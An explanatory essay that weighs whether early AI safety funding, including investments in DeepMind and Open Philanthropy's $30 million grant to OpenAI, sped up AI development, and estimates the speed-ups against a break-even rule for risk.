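# Whether early AI safety funding sped up AI, and whether that risk justified spending slowly

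## How money given for safety could speed up AI

From about 2010, a small number of people who feared that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe began spending money to prevent one. Some of the money paid for research and advocacy, and some went to the companies building advanced AI, as investments or grants. People now cite this history to defend other funders who spent slowly in the same years. They argue that if safety money could bring the danger closer, those funders were right to hold it back.

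Safety work here means research, policy or advocacy meant to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or useful. A frontier lab is a company building the most capable AI systems of its time. A speed-up is the number of days by which an act makes powerful AI arrive earlier than it otherwise would. An act backfires if people meant it to lower AI risk but it raises that risk on balance.

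### The main funders

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, including the frontier labs DeepMind and Anthropic, because he thought AI was a threat and hoped to steer it. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" by buying shares in labs that would otherwise go to investors indifferent to the threat. By 2023 he had concluded that this plan had failed.

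Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the largest early funder of AI safety. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI risk a major priority in 2016 and has since acknowledged that it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile.

Many of the people involved belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. Other large donors were active only for a time. Elon Musk funded most of an early research grant programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn co-founded, before turning to OpenAI. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic.

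### Five routes from safety money to faster AI

In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Remmelt (2023) listed the direct funding and indirect help that labs had received from people worried about AI. The list and the discussion under it give examples of most of the routes below.

1. Cash lets a lab hire researchers and buy computing power. Tallinn and Musk both put early money into DeepMind.
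2. Endorsement helps a lab recruit, because people who care about safety are readier to work where a respected safety funder has given its backing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, named this as the main possible harm of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI.
3. People whom safety funders have trained or advised move into capabilities work. Remmelt counts among the indirect help the research training of AI Safety Camp and the job recommendations of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.
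4. Safety research produces spillover, meaning progress in capabilities as a by-product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, began partly as safety research at OpenAI and went into ChatGPT, the company's chatbot.
5. Publicity about the danger also advertises the technology, and can draw in new competitors. Musk attended the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference and afterwards co-founded OpenAI.

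Only the first of these requires a funder to pay a lab. A donor who gave only to universities and non-profits could still speed up AI through the people it trained, the results it published or the attention it attracted. The size of a donation is also a poor guide to its effect. In a reply to Remmelt, Greenblatt guessed that people with effective altruist or similar motives had brought powerful AI forward by between six months and three years through their work at OpenAI, and that the money had contributed relatively little. He added that the grant was not the reason most of those people worked there.

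### Sooner, fiercer or worse

The complaint that safety money "accelerated AI" can mean that powerful AI arrived sooner, that labs competed harder, or that the money did more harm than good. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

A new lab that only reproduces what its rivals can do might hardly change when powerful AI arrives, but still leave every lab with less time for testing and less hope of an agreement to slow down. Tallinn had this concern about Anthropic, telling Semafor that a safety-focused company was welcome but also that "this is proliferation". Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, raised a similar concern when he criticised ChatGPT's release. Besides the lost time, he worried about how many companies it had drawn in, and expected regulation to be harder with both Microsoft and Google committed to the race. Another commenter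 answered that very large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, in which case the release might have made regulation easier.

Speeding up AI does not necessarily make the outcome worse. Greenblatt gave the hypothetical example of a grant that made the race 0.001 percent faster but left OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). He considered that a very good trade, though he thought the true speed-up was probably far larger. Paul Christiano, who led much of the RLHF work at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that holding back useful techniques creates an overhang, a gap between what AI systems can do and what people believe they can do. When the gap closes, progress comes in a rush, which partly cancels the earlier delay and happens at a time when rapid progress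 is more dangerous.

A person's answer also depends on whose interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that for people now alive, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But he leaves out the standpoint of most safety funders, who gave to minimise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). The rest of this discussion takes the funders' standpoint, because the dispute is about whether they served that aim.

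### Replacement

Replacement is the extent to which other money or people would have filled the gap if a funder or worker had stayed away. Most of the dispute depends on it, because a speed-up is measured against what would have happened otherwise, and not all of a lab's later success is due to its first investor.

Suppose a safety-minded donor puts $10 million into a new lab. If the lab would never have existed without that money, the donor's effect includes everything the lab did to the pace of AI. If another investor would have paid two months later, the donor moved the lab's work forward by two months. The frontier moved by less, since other labs were working too. Christiano called replacement "a huge correction term" in such estimates, and suggested asking how many dollars of investment an act brought forward, and by how long.

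The correction also applies to benefits. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, then developing it for the sake of safety achieved nothing, good or bad. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in science and engineering. His reply is sound, but someone who defends an investment by saying that the lab would have found the money elsewhere, and also claims that the investment made the lab safer, has to name something the replacement investor would not have done, such as asking for a particular board member.

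*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, makes two arguments against the replacement defence. The first is that progress is roughly exponential in its early phase, so a small early push has large effects later. With exponential growth alone, the push adds more capability each year, but it does not bring later advances forward by any more time. If an index of capability doubles every year and a discovery permanently raises it by 1 percent, every later level arrives about five days sooner, whether the discovery came in 2015 or 2022. For the time saved to grow, the push must change the rate of growth, for example by persuading investors to put in money they would otherwise have withheld. That can happen, and the dispute over ChatGPT is largely about whether it did.

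Conjecture also argues that if every safety researcher reasons that someone else would have done the work, the small accelerations add up. This point is harder to answer, especially since the "someone else" may be a colleague who is reasoning in the same way. Habryka argued to Christiano that the people who would supposedly have built RLHF in his place were themselves motivated by safety, and might have stopped if someone had convinced them that it would speed up AI products. An estimate of how much work others would have done anyway should therefore count only the people and money that the same worry would not have kept away. This changes little for venture capital, but it could change the conclusion for a research team made up largely of people worried about AI.

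### A break-even rule

With replacement taken into account, a grant is worth making if

r > t × h

where r is the risk of catastrophe that the grant removes, in percentage points, t is the speed-up in days, and h is the risk added by each day of lost preparation. Any harm from fiercer competition has to come off r before the comparison.

For illustration only, suppose that losing a year of preparation adds 2 percentage points of risk. Losing a week then adds about 0.038 points. A grant that brings powerful AI forward by a week offsets that added risk if it has roughly a 1 in 2,600 chance of averting a catastrophe. The same arithmetic applies to Greenblatt's hypothetical. Nick Laing, the commenter he was answering, felt that a speed-up of 0.1 percent would outweigh a lab's becoming 5 percent more focused on alignment, though he was unsure. If powerful AI is twenty years away, 0.1 percent is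 about a week. Their disagreement is then about whether that shift in one lab's focus would remove more or less than 0.04 points of risk.

The table puts published guesses about t through the rule, with the same illustrative h throughout. None of them concerns a grant as such.

| Act | Source of the guess | Speed-up | Risk the act had to remove to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher's work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano, on his own work | "a few days" (taken here as 4) | 0.02 points |
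| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.04 to 0.15 points |
| Release of ChatGPT | Habryka, replying to Christiano | 8 to 16 weeks | 0.3 to 0.6 points |
| Work at OpenAI by people with effective altruist or similar motives | Greenblatt, replying to Remmelt | 6 months to 3 years | 1 to 6 points |

These estimates all come from people close to the events, and none is based on measurement. Christiano called the figure for his own work a wild guess. The required benefit ranges from 0.02 points, which a modestly useful research programme might plausibly provide, to 6 points, which hardly any could.

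The value of h is no better known. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gave a worked example in which careful regulation of the period between AI that automates all coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled that regulation as a twelve-month pause. A 35-point cut over a year is nearly 0.1 point a day, about seventeen times the illustrative figure. But the size of the cut depends heavily on the starting risk, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If a year's pause cut a 5 percent risk in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 2.3 points, close to the illustration. Extra time also helps only if safety research uses it to reduce the risk, and Gan stresses that nobody has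 measured how well it does so.

The harm from speeding up AI also depends on when the time is lost. The AI Futures Project holds that extra time is worth much more late in AI's development than early, because the risk is higher then and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Christiano similarly argued that losing a week in 2018 did little harm because so little work to reduce AI risk was going on that year. Whether he is right depends on what makes safety work grow. If it grows in response to AI systems themselves, as researchers get dangerous behaviour to study, then an early speed-up removes a week when little safety work was happening and keeps the more important later ones. But if safety work grows with time, as students graduate and institutions mature, the week lost is effectively the last one, when the field would have been largest. Both are partly true, so a speed-up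 in the 2010s probably did some harm, but less per day than one in the 2020s.

Because r, t and h are all so uncertain, a funder may not know whether a grant's total effect would be good or bad, a problem called sign uncertainty. For example, a grant might remove between 0 and 0.2 points of risk and bring AI forward by between zero and four weeks. Using the illustrative value of h, its total effect would lie between 0.15 points of harm and 0.2 points of good. If every value within the ranges for risk and time is equally likely, the average effect is slightly good, so a funder who goes by averages would still make the grant.

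Speeding up AI is only one reason to doubt that safety funding does good. When Open Philanthropy took up AI safety in 2016, its head, Karnofsky, warned in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that "it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good". He listed alarmist press coverage, premature regulation, and the risk that AI researchers would turn against the whole subject, but he did not list faster AI development. He even counted slower AI development among the harms of bad regulation, because he thought the AI systems of the time posed few risks and did much good.

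The argument for holding back that the cases can test is that, in the years when funders spent slowly, more money for AI safety might well have brought powerful AI forward and so added more risk than it removed, and that nobody could reliably tell the harmful grants from the helpful ones in advance. On this view, a careful funder was therefore right to spend little and wait until the effects of its money were clearer.

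## DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI, 2010 to 2015

The London company DeepMind was the first of today's frontier labs, and people worried about AI helped start it. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer program that could do any intellectual task a person can. In 2009 one of them, Shane Legg, gave a lecture predicting that machines would overtake human intelligence by about 2030 and might threaten humanity. Sebastian Mallaby published a biography of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in 2026. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that Legg's lecture led to the founding of the company. The lecture brought Hassabis a co-founder, but he had wanted to build powerful AI since he was 17.

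### The introduction to Peter Thiel

In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference about machines more intelligent than people. The institute that ran it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was the best-known writer on the dangers of AI. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, paid for the conference. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* mentions that he was also an early funder of MIRI.

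Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel. The Millicosm blog's *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography recounts that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky then introduced him to Thiel. Hassabis had once been the second-best chess player of his age in the world, and he talked to Thiel, also a keen player, about bishops and knights. He pitched the company the next day.

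Thiel and his firm, Founders Fund, invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) for roughly half the company. Hodson puts the whole round at £2 million, so other investors supplied about £600,000. Mallaby therefore exaggerated slightly when he said at a Council on Foreign Relations book launch that Hassabis had "no plan B", since nobody else would back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. Even within Founders Fund, most of the support came from one partner, Luke Nosek, who promised to fly to London for board meetings.

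### Which investors were afraid of AI

Thiel did not invest out of fear of AI. At the 2009 Summit he had said that his greatest worry was that the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence far surpasses ours, would take too long to come, not that robots would rise up. He thought the world needed new technology to prevent economic decline. Nosek had done well from an early investment in Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and was looking for the next Musk.

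Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind because he feared AI. He had read hundreds of thousands of words by Yudkowsky, and after they met in March 2009 he was convinced that he had to do something about AI. He sat on DeepMind's board, but he invested later and less than people often suppose. Replying to the claim in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that he had missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 percent. If his money displaced that of careless investors, it displaced very little. When Google bought the company, Thiel's Founders Fund held 4.5 million of its 16.4 million shares, or 27 percent, according to company records in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*.

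Musk's motives were mixed. In about 2012 he met Hassabis, who was already building AGI, and told him about his plan to settle Mars, partly as a refuge from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines could follow people there. Metz and colleagues write that Musk had not thought of this danger, and that he soon invested to be closer to the technology. Mallaby writes that Musk fell silent and then decided that he wanted to do AI too, because he meant to be the dominant industrialist of the century. The two accounts are compatible, and together they give the clearest example from these years of a warning that drew in a competitor.

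### The sale to Google

By then, large companies were taking an interest. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students published results from a neural network, a program that learns from examples through layers of simple connected units. It recognised everyday objects with an accuracy that surprised other scientists. The Chinese company Baidu offered the three $12 million. They instead held an auction among Google, Microsoft, Baidu and, briefly, DeepMind, and joined Google for $44 million. By the end of the year both Google and Facebook were trying to buy DeepMind.

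Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Accounts differ on why he changed his mind. Hodson, whom Hassabis refused to see, wrote that the company had plenty of cash, while the *Book review* of Mallaby's biography on LessWrong describes a growing shortage. Thiel had decided by late 2012 that AI was too expensive and too mainstream for him, and Founders Fund backed out of leading the third round at the last minute, though it still invested. The review's account is probably more accurate, because it draws on Mallaby's book and Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length. Either way, Hassabis wanted computing power that only a very large company could provide. When Musk tried to buy DeepMind, Hassabis pointed out that Musk had almost none.

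Google bought DeepMind for about $650 million in January 2014. It accepted two conditions, that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board would oversee any AGI. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused the conditions.

The sale to Google probably sped up AI more than all the early investments did. Mallaby estimates that Google spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the next ten years, about 4,000 times Thiel's first investment. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and feared AI, may have helped bring about the sale. He had boasted of his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and the LessWrong reviewer thinks this may have prompted the purchase. But Google would very likely have found DeepMind without Musk, because Page had also seen DeepMind's software teach itself to play Atari games, and Google had just outbid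 three rivals for Hinton.

The safety conditions did not hold. In *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, Mallaby told Jack Goldsmith that Google broke its promise of independent oversight and that Hassabis fought privately from 2016 to 2019 to restore it. He failed, and Google now supplies AI to the American national security establishment. But in 2023 Hassabis privately suggested that the British prime minister hold an international discussion of AI safety and invite China. An AI chief who had never worried about safety would have been less likely to do that. This was a real benefit, though small compared with what Hassabis had hoped for.

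### A rival to Google

Musk lost his influence over DeepMind when it was sold. Over the following year, alarm about AI spread well beyond Yudkowsky's readers. In the summer of 2014, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine much smarter than people could escape their control. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI research. Remmelt lists the conference as indirect help to the labs.

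Musk's attendance is weak evidence that the conference led him to co-found OpenAI. He had been worried about AI since about 2012, and he had tried to buy DeepMind before either Bostrom's book or the conference. The book and the conference may have hardened his views, and they may have influenced Sam Altman more than Musk. Altman then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator and had read the book.

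Altman proposed the new lab. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects his messages to Musk, which came out in their later court case. On 25 May 2015 he wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he suggested a mission of building the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar (the founder of eBay) and Dustin Moskovitz of Open Philanthropy. Musk agreed to all of it the same day.

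Musk later gave a different account, testifying in court in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Metz and colleagues place this quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If they are right, Musk had accepted Altman's plan some days before the insult. He also had a reason to emphasize safety in court, since he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. The emails are better evidence because their writers had no lawsuit in mind, and they support the central point that Musk and Altman both feared what would happen if Google developed advanced AI first.

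In August 2015 Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and another early backer of OpenAI, also attended. Both men heard DeepMind's plans, and OpenAI launched publicly four months later. Hassabis felt that the two had double-crossed him.

### Whether alarm created the competition

Mallaby found that the early labs all began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity. Legg's warning helped bring DeepMind together, fear of Google's DeepMind led to the founding of OpenAI, and in 2021 people who distrusted OpenAI left to start Anthropic. On this evidence, the warnings attracted the people who then raced one another to build AI.

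In his first email, Altman reasoned that powerful AI is dangerous and nobody can stop it, so the outcome depends on who builds it first, and that should be someone more responsible than Google. This reasoning turned worry about AI into a case for starting a competing lab. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued that powerful AI is dangerous, but the founders added the beliefs that it could not be stopped and that a new lab would behave better. Tallinn had heard the same warnings and responded by buying a small stake in DeepMind and gaining a say on its board. A warning therefore did not have to lead to a rival lab, but it was more likely to when it reached rich, ambitious people who saw no way to stop the technology.

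OpenAI's early conduct also intensified the competition. Tallinn told the physicist Steve Hsu in 2026 that Hassabis had planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. The plan stopped working once OpenAI existed, and became even less workable once Anthropic and Musk's later company, xAI, joined in, because people and ideas moved between the labs and kept them at a similar level. In February 2016 Musk urged his colleagues to work with "a high sense of urgency" and wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The month before, a correspondent had warned him that publishing all of OpenAI's research might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, the lab's chief scientist, replied that it would make sense to share less as AGI came closer, but that openness was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

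However, companies were already spending heavily on AI. Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid for Hinton three years before OpenAI began, and fear of a catastrophe was not their motive. OpenAI's emails show that by early 2016 Facebook had offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year and was paying another candidate $800,000, while Apple was offering people $550,000. OpenAI's first offers were for $175,000. It raised them by $100,000 to keep up with the market, after hearing that DeepMind was about to make its recruits large counteroffers.

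OpenAI did not have much money at first. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion because he thought anything near $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. The non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from everyone else, according to Fortune (2024). Google was spending several times that on DeepMind every year. Most of OpenAI's early researchers would otherwise have done similar work at Google, Facebook or a university. DeepMind regretted losing Sutskever, whom it had tried hard to keep at Google, but it thought it was far ahead and did not take OpenAI seriously as a competitor until ChatGPT came out in 2022.

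Mallaby leans towards the view that the race would have happened anyway. The LessWrong reviewer doubts this, because Musk and Altman's reasons for starting a second lab seem to have had nothing to do with rivalry with China, which people now give as the reason a race was unavoidable. Each is partly right. Large companies would have competed over AI whatever Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written, so Hassabis's comfortable lead was never safe. But those companies mostly wanted better products, and without OpenAI, a second well-funded lab aiming openly at AGI might have taken years longer to appear. OpenAI also bet on engineering and very large systems, which Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged as brute force. By about 2019 DeepMind had fallen behind because it had underestimated how much could be gained from size alone. DeepMind was the obvious substitute for OpenAI, but only a partial one,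 because its leading researchers did not believe in OpenAI's approach.

The alarm therefore contributed much to the founding of OpenAI, but much less to the competition as a whole. Most of the resulting speed-up came after 2019, when OpenAI had Microsoft's money and its large language models had begun to work.

### Why a small sum mattered more in 2010

Funders were hardest to replace when DeepMind began. London had almost no investors who would take such a risk, AI could not yet recognise a photograph of a cat, and about $2 million bought half of a company that would become a frontier lab. Without Thiel, Hassabis would have had to start with much less money or wait.

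Without Thiel, Hassabis might soon have found other funding. Thiel told Mallaby that building AGI was the one company Hassabis had in him, and people of that kind seldom give up. Within about two years, Hinton's results had changed the market and two of the world's richest companies wanted to buy DeepMind. A reasonable guess is therefore that Thiel's money brought the company forward by up to two years. It moved the frontier of AI by much less. If DeepMind accounted for a tenth of the progress towards powerful AI, an illustrative figure, delaying its work by two years would have set the whole field back by about ten weeks. At the illustrative rate of two percentage points of added risk for each lost year, an act that sped up AI by ten weeks would have to remove about 0.4 points of risk to break even.

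That is a large effect for so small a sum, and people who fear that safety funding backfires can fairly cite it. But the money came from Thiel, who wanted AI sooner. The people worried about AI supplied a stage, an audience and an introduction, which cost them little. Hassabis could still have met Thiel at the Summit if every safety funder of the time had spent nothing. Tallinn and Musk invested in later rounds, when other buyers were beginning to appear, and more money from people like them might have slowed AI down by letting DeepMind stay independent of Google for longer.

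By the time OpenAI was founded, a few million dollars no longer bought much. Thiel's entire first investment in DeepMind would have covered less than two years of the pay Facebook offered that researcher.

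## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, fifteen months after OpenAI launched, Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million. Unlike Thiel, who had backed DeepMind because he wanted AI sooner, Open Philanthropy wanted to prevent a catastrophe. It funded a lab that was trying to build AGI because it hoped to influence how that lab behaved.

### What Open Philanthropy hoped to gain

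*OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the terms. Open Philanthropy would pay $10 million a year for three years, and OpenAI could spend the money as it liked. As a donor, Open Philanthropy got no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee the lab's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems, and "high-quality basic research", which at a lab like OpenAI could easily include capabilities work.

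OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant in response. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI and wrote that the case for the grant depended on that partnership. But it also thought general support for OpenAI was "likely beneficial on its own". It knew that most of the lab's work went into advancing the state of the art, so it must have believed that paying for capabilities work, at least at this lab, would probably do good.

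Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with a company that was trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The company also had to be advancing the field and employing top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, and a smaller company, Vicarious, was a possible third. If such labs overtook universities, much of the technical safety work would have to happen inside them. A leading lab could also make AI safety respectable and offer careers to researchers who cared about it.

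Open Philanthropy expected readers to wonder why this grant was so much larger than its others in the field. It argued that AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came within about twenty years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any group working only on reducing the risk. It also distrusted plans that looked more than ten years ahead, and preferred a close relationship with an important lab to backing a single line of research. Its prediction about OpenAI's importance turned out to be right.

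Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are relevant because Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers in deciding which labs mattered most, though the ties do not make the grant a bad one.

### The risk it did not discuss

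Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether its money might speed up AI. It came closest when it described an earlier disagreement with OpenAI, which had promised at its launch to spread AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents. That disagreement was about access to powerful AI and had little to do with how soon it would arrive. Open Philanthropy's only comment on the pace of AI was that it broadly expected further progress in AI research to be good for society. Karnofsky's essay from the year before likewise did not include faster AI development in its list of ways a funder could do harm.

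Other people raised the danger at the time. The blogger Ben Hoffman (not Reid Hoffman, OpenAI's early backer), one of the grant's sharpest critics in 2017, argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that a second credible lab made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. With a close rival, he wrote, DeepMind would find it harder to stop and check its work. However, he thought it more likely that neither lab was working on anything that would lead to superintelligence, in which case OpenAI did harm by drawing money, attention and talented people away from groups that worked on alignment, rather than by speeding up AI.

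A second post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), noted that $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted something else, most likely the public backing of the largest funder in AI safety. By his count the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants put together, so newcomers would take it as a strong endorsement. A reader objected that the $1 billion had only been pledged, and that OpenAI might badly need the $30 million. Hoffman answered that this would be worse, because Open Philanthropy would then have substantially enlarged an organisation that was adding to the danger.

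Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally every year and more deeply after three years, before deciding whether to renew the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had changed anything concrete at OpenAI, whether OpenAI was still one of the leading labs, and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. In July 2025, eight years after the grant, its page on the grant included no such review, and it appears never to have published one elsewhere. It does not seem to have renewed the grant either, because donations to OpenAI's non-profit fell to $2.7 million in 2020, too little to include another $10 million a year.

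### How much the money mattered

According to a widely repeated figure, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. This implies that it spent about $32 million in total. One year's instalment of the grant would have covered nearly a third of that. OpenAI's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show a slightly lower total, which makes the instalment's share slightly higher.

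| Year | Donations to OpenAI's non-profit | Its spending | $10 million as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | (before the grant) |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 35 percent |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 19 percent |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | (most spending had moved to a new for-profit company) |

The reader who doubted the billion-dollar pledge was right. Donations over the four years came to $130.5 million, so the grant made up 23 percent of them, not 3 percent. In the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer said Musk had donated $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* gives $44 million. By either figure, Open Philanthropy gave at least two thirds as much as Musk,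 OpenAI's best-known founder.

The money may also have arrived faster than planned. OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, reports a $20 million gift that a donor pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018. It does not name the donor, but Open Philanthropy would still have owed exactly $20 million after a first payment of $10 million. If the gift was Open Philanthropy's, it paid for 39 percent of OpenAI's spending in 2018. That year was difficult because Musk left the board in February, and OpenAI ended it with net assets of $2.2 million, enough for about two weeks of spending.

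The grant was a large part of OpenAI's budget before Microsoft invested. Its effect on the pace of AI depends on what would have happened without it. Other donors might have given more, or OpenAI might have spent less or turned to investors sooner.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky. He concluded that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and would then have brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. He also thought the first donors might have promised more. By his account, Altman was not pleading for the money and would have been relaxed about a refusal. Moskovitz hoped the grant had slowed AI down, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped AI up.

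Some evidence suggests that other donors would have stepped in. YC Org, a non-profit connected with Altman's Y Combinator, gave OpenAI $16.0 million in 2017, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI*. Altman had also lent the lab $10 million when it started, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. But Musk, the wealthiest donor, was leaving, and the others might not have replaced the whole $30 million in 2018.

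Investors could more plausibly have replaced the grant, but one commenter doubted even this. In the commenter's example, each attempt at frontier research costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 percent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract serious investment. A lab with $100 million can make 100 attempts, which give it a 63 percent chance of at least one success. With $130 million it can make 130 attempts, and the chance is 73 percent. On these invented numbers, the grant would have made a breakthrough before the money ran out about 10 percentage points more likely, and without it Microsoft might never have invested.

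Moskovitz replied that investors do not wait for a breakthrough. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, the possible third lab on Open Philanthropy's list, and had seen it raise money repeatedly with a good story and some modest milestones. He also argued that OpenAI needed only about $30 million to survive without the grant, at whatever valuation it could get, rather than $1 billion. This is the better argument, given how much large companies were then paying for the kind of people OpenAI employed. But it does not show that the grant slowed anything. If OpenAI had gone to investors in 2018, it would have had less to show them than it had in 2019, and it would probably have raised less.

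The accounts can be used to estimate a rough ceiling on the speed-up. At OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, $30 million lasted seven months. Without the grant, powerful AI would have come about three weeks later if nobody had replaced the money, OpenAI's work had slipped by the full seven months, and the lab accounted for a tenth of progress towards powerful AI, the same illustrative share used for DeepMind. If other funders had replaced four fifths of the money, the delay would have been about four days. At the illustrative rate of two percentage points of added risk for each lost year, the grant had to reduce risk by between 0.02 and 0.12 percentage points to break even.

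This calculation covers only the grant money. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, more than 400 times the grant, so Open Philanthropy's money soon mattered little. Its endorsement may have had a longer effect, if it made people who worried about AI more willing to work at OpenAI.

### What happened to the board seat

OpenAI's tax filing for 2017, the year Karnofsky joined the board, lists him as one of five directors, along with Altman, Musk, and the lab's chief technology officer and chief operating officer. The board soon grew, and by 2021 he was one of about nine directors, so he had a smaller share of the votes as the decisions became more important.

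Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence what Karnofsky achieved there. Moskovitz described him as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to prove what difference any one director makes, and that he was unsure how much the law allowed him to share. During Karnofsky's time on the board, OpenAI adopted a charter in which it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It also set up its for-profit company under the control of the non-profit board. Open Philanthropy wanted decisions like these. In the same years, OpenAI took Microsoft's first $1 billion and built GPT-3, the large language model from which it later developed ChatGPT. There is no public evidence that Karnofsky was responsible for the good decisions or that he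 tried to prevent the risky ones.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had left OpenAI and helped to found its rival Anthropic. That September OpenAI (2021) appointed Helen Toner, the director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. She had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, and some people think that Karnofsky recommended her. But the published terms of the grant gave Open Philanthropy no right to choose his successor, and its three years of funding had already ended, so Toner's seat was at most an indirect result of the grant.

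Toner's board seat became important when three other directors left in 2023, leaving six. On 17 November she and three colleagues voted to remove Altman as chief executive. The board's stated reason, according to the Wikipedia article *Helen Toner*, was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. He had also tried to push Toner out over an academic paper that he considered critical of OpenAI. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) mentions that people also cited worries about AI safety as the reason for his removal.

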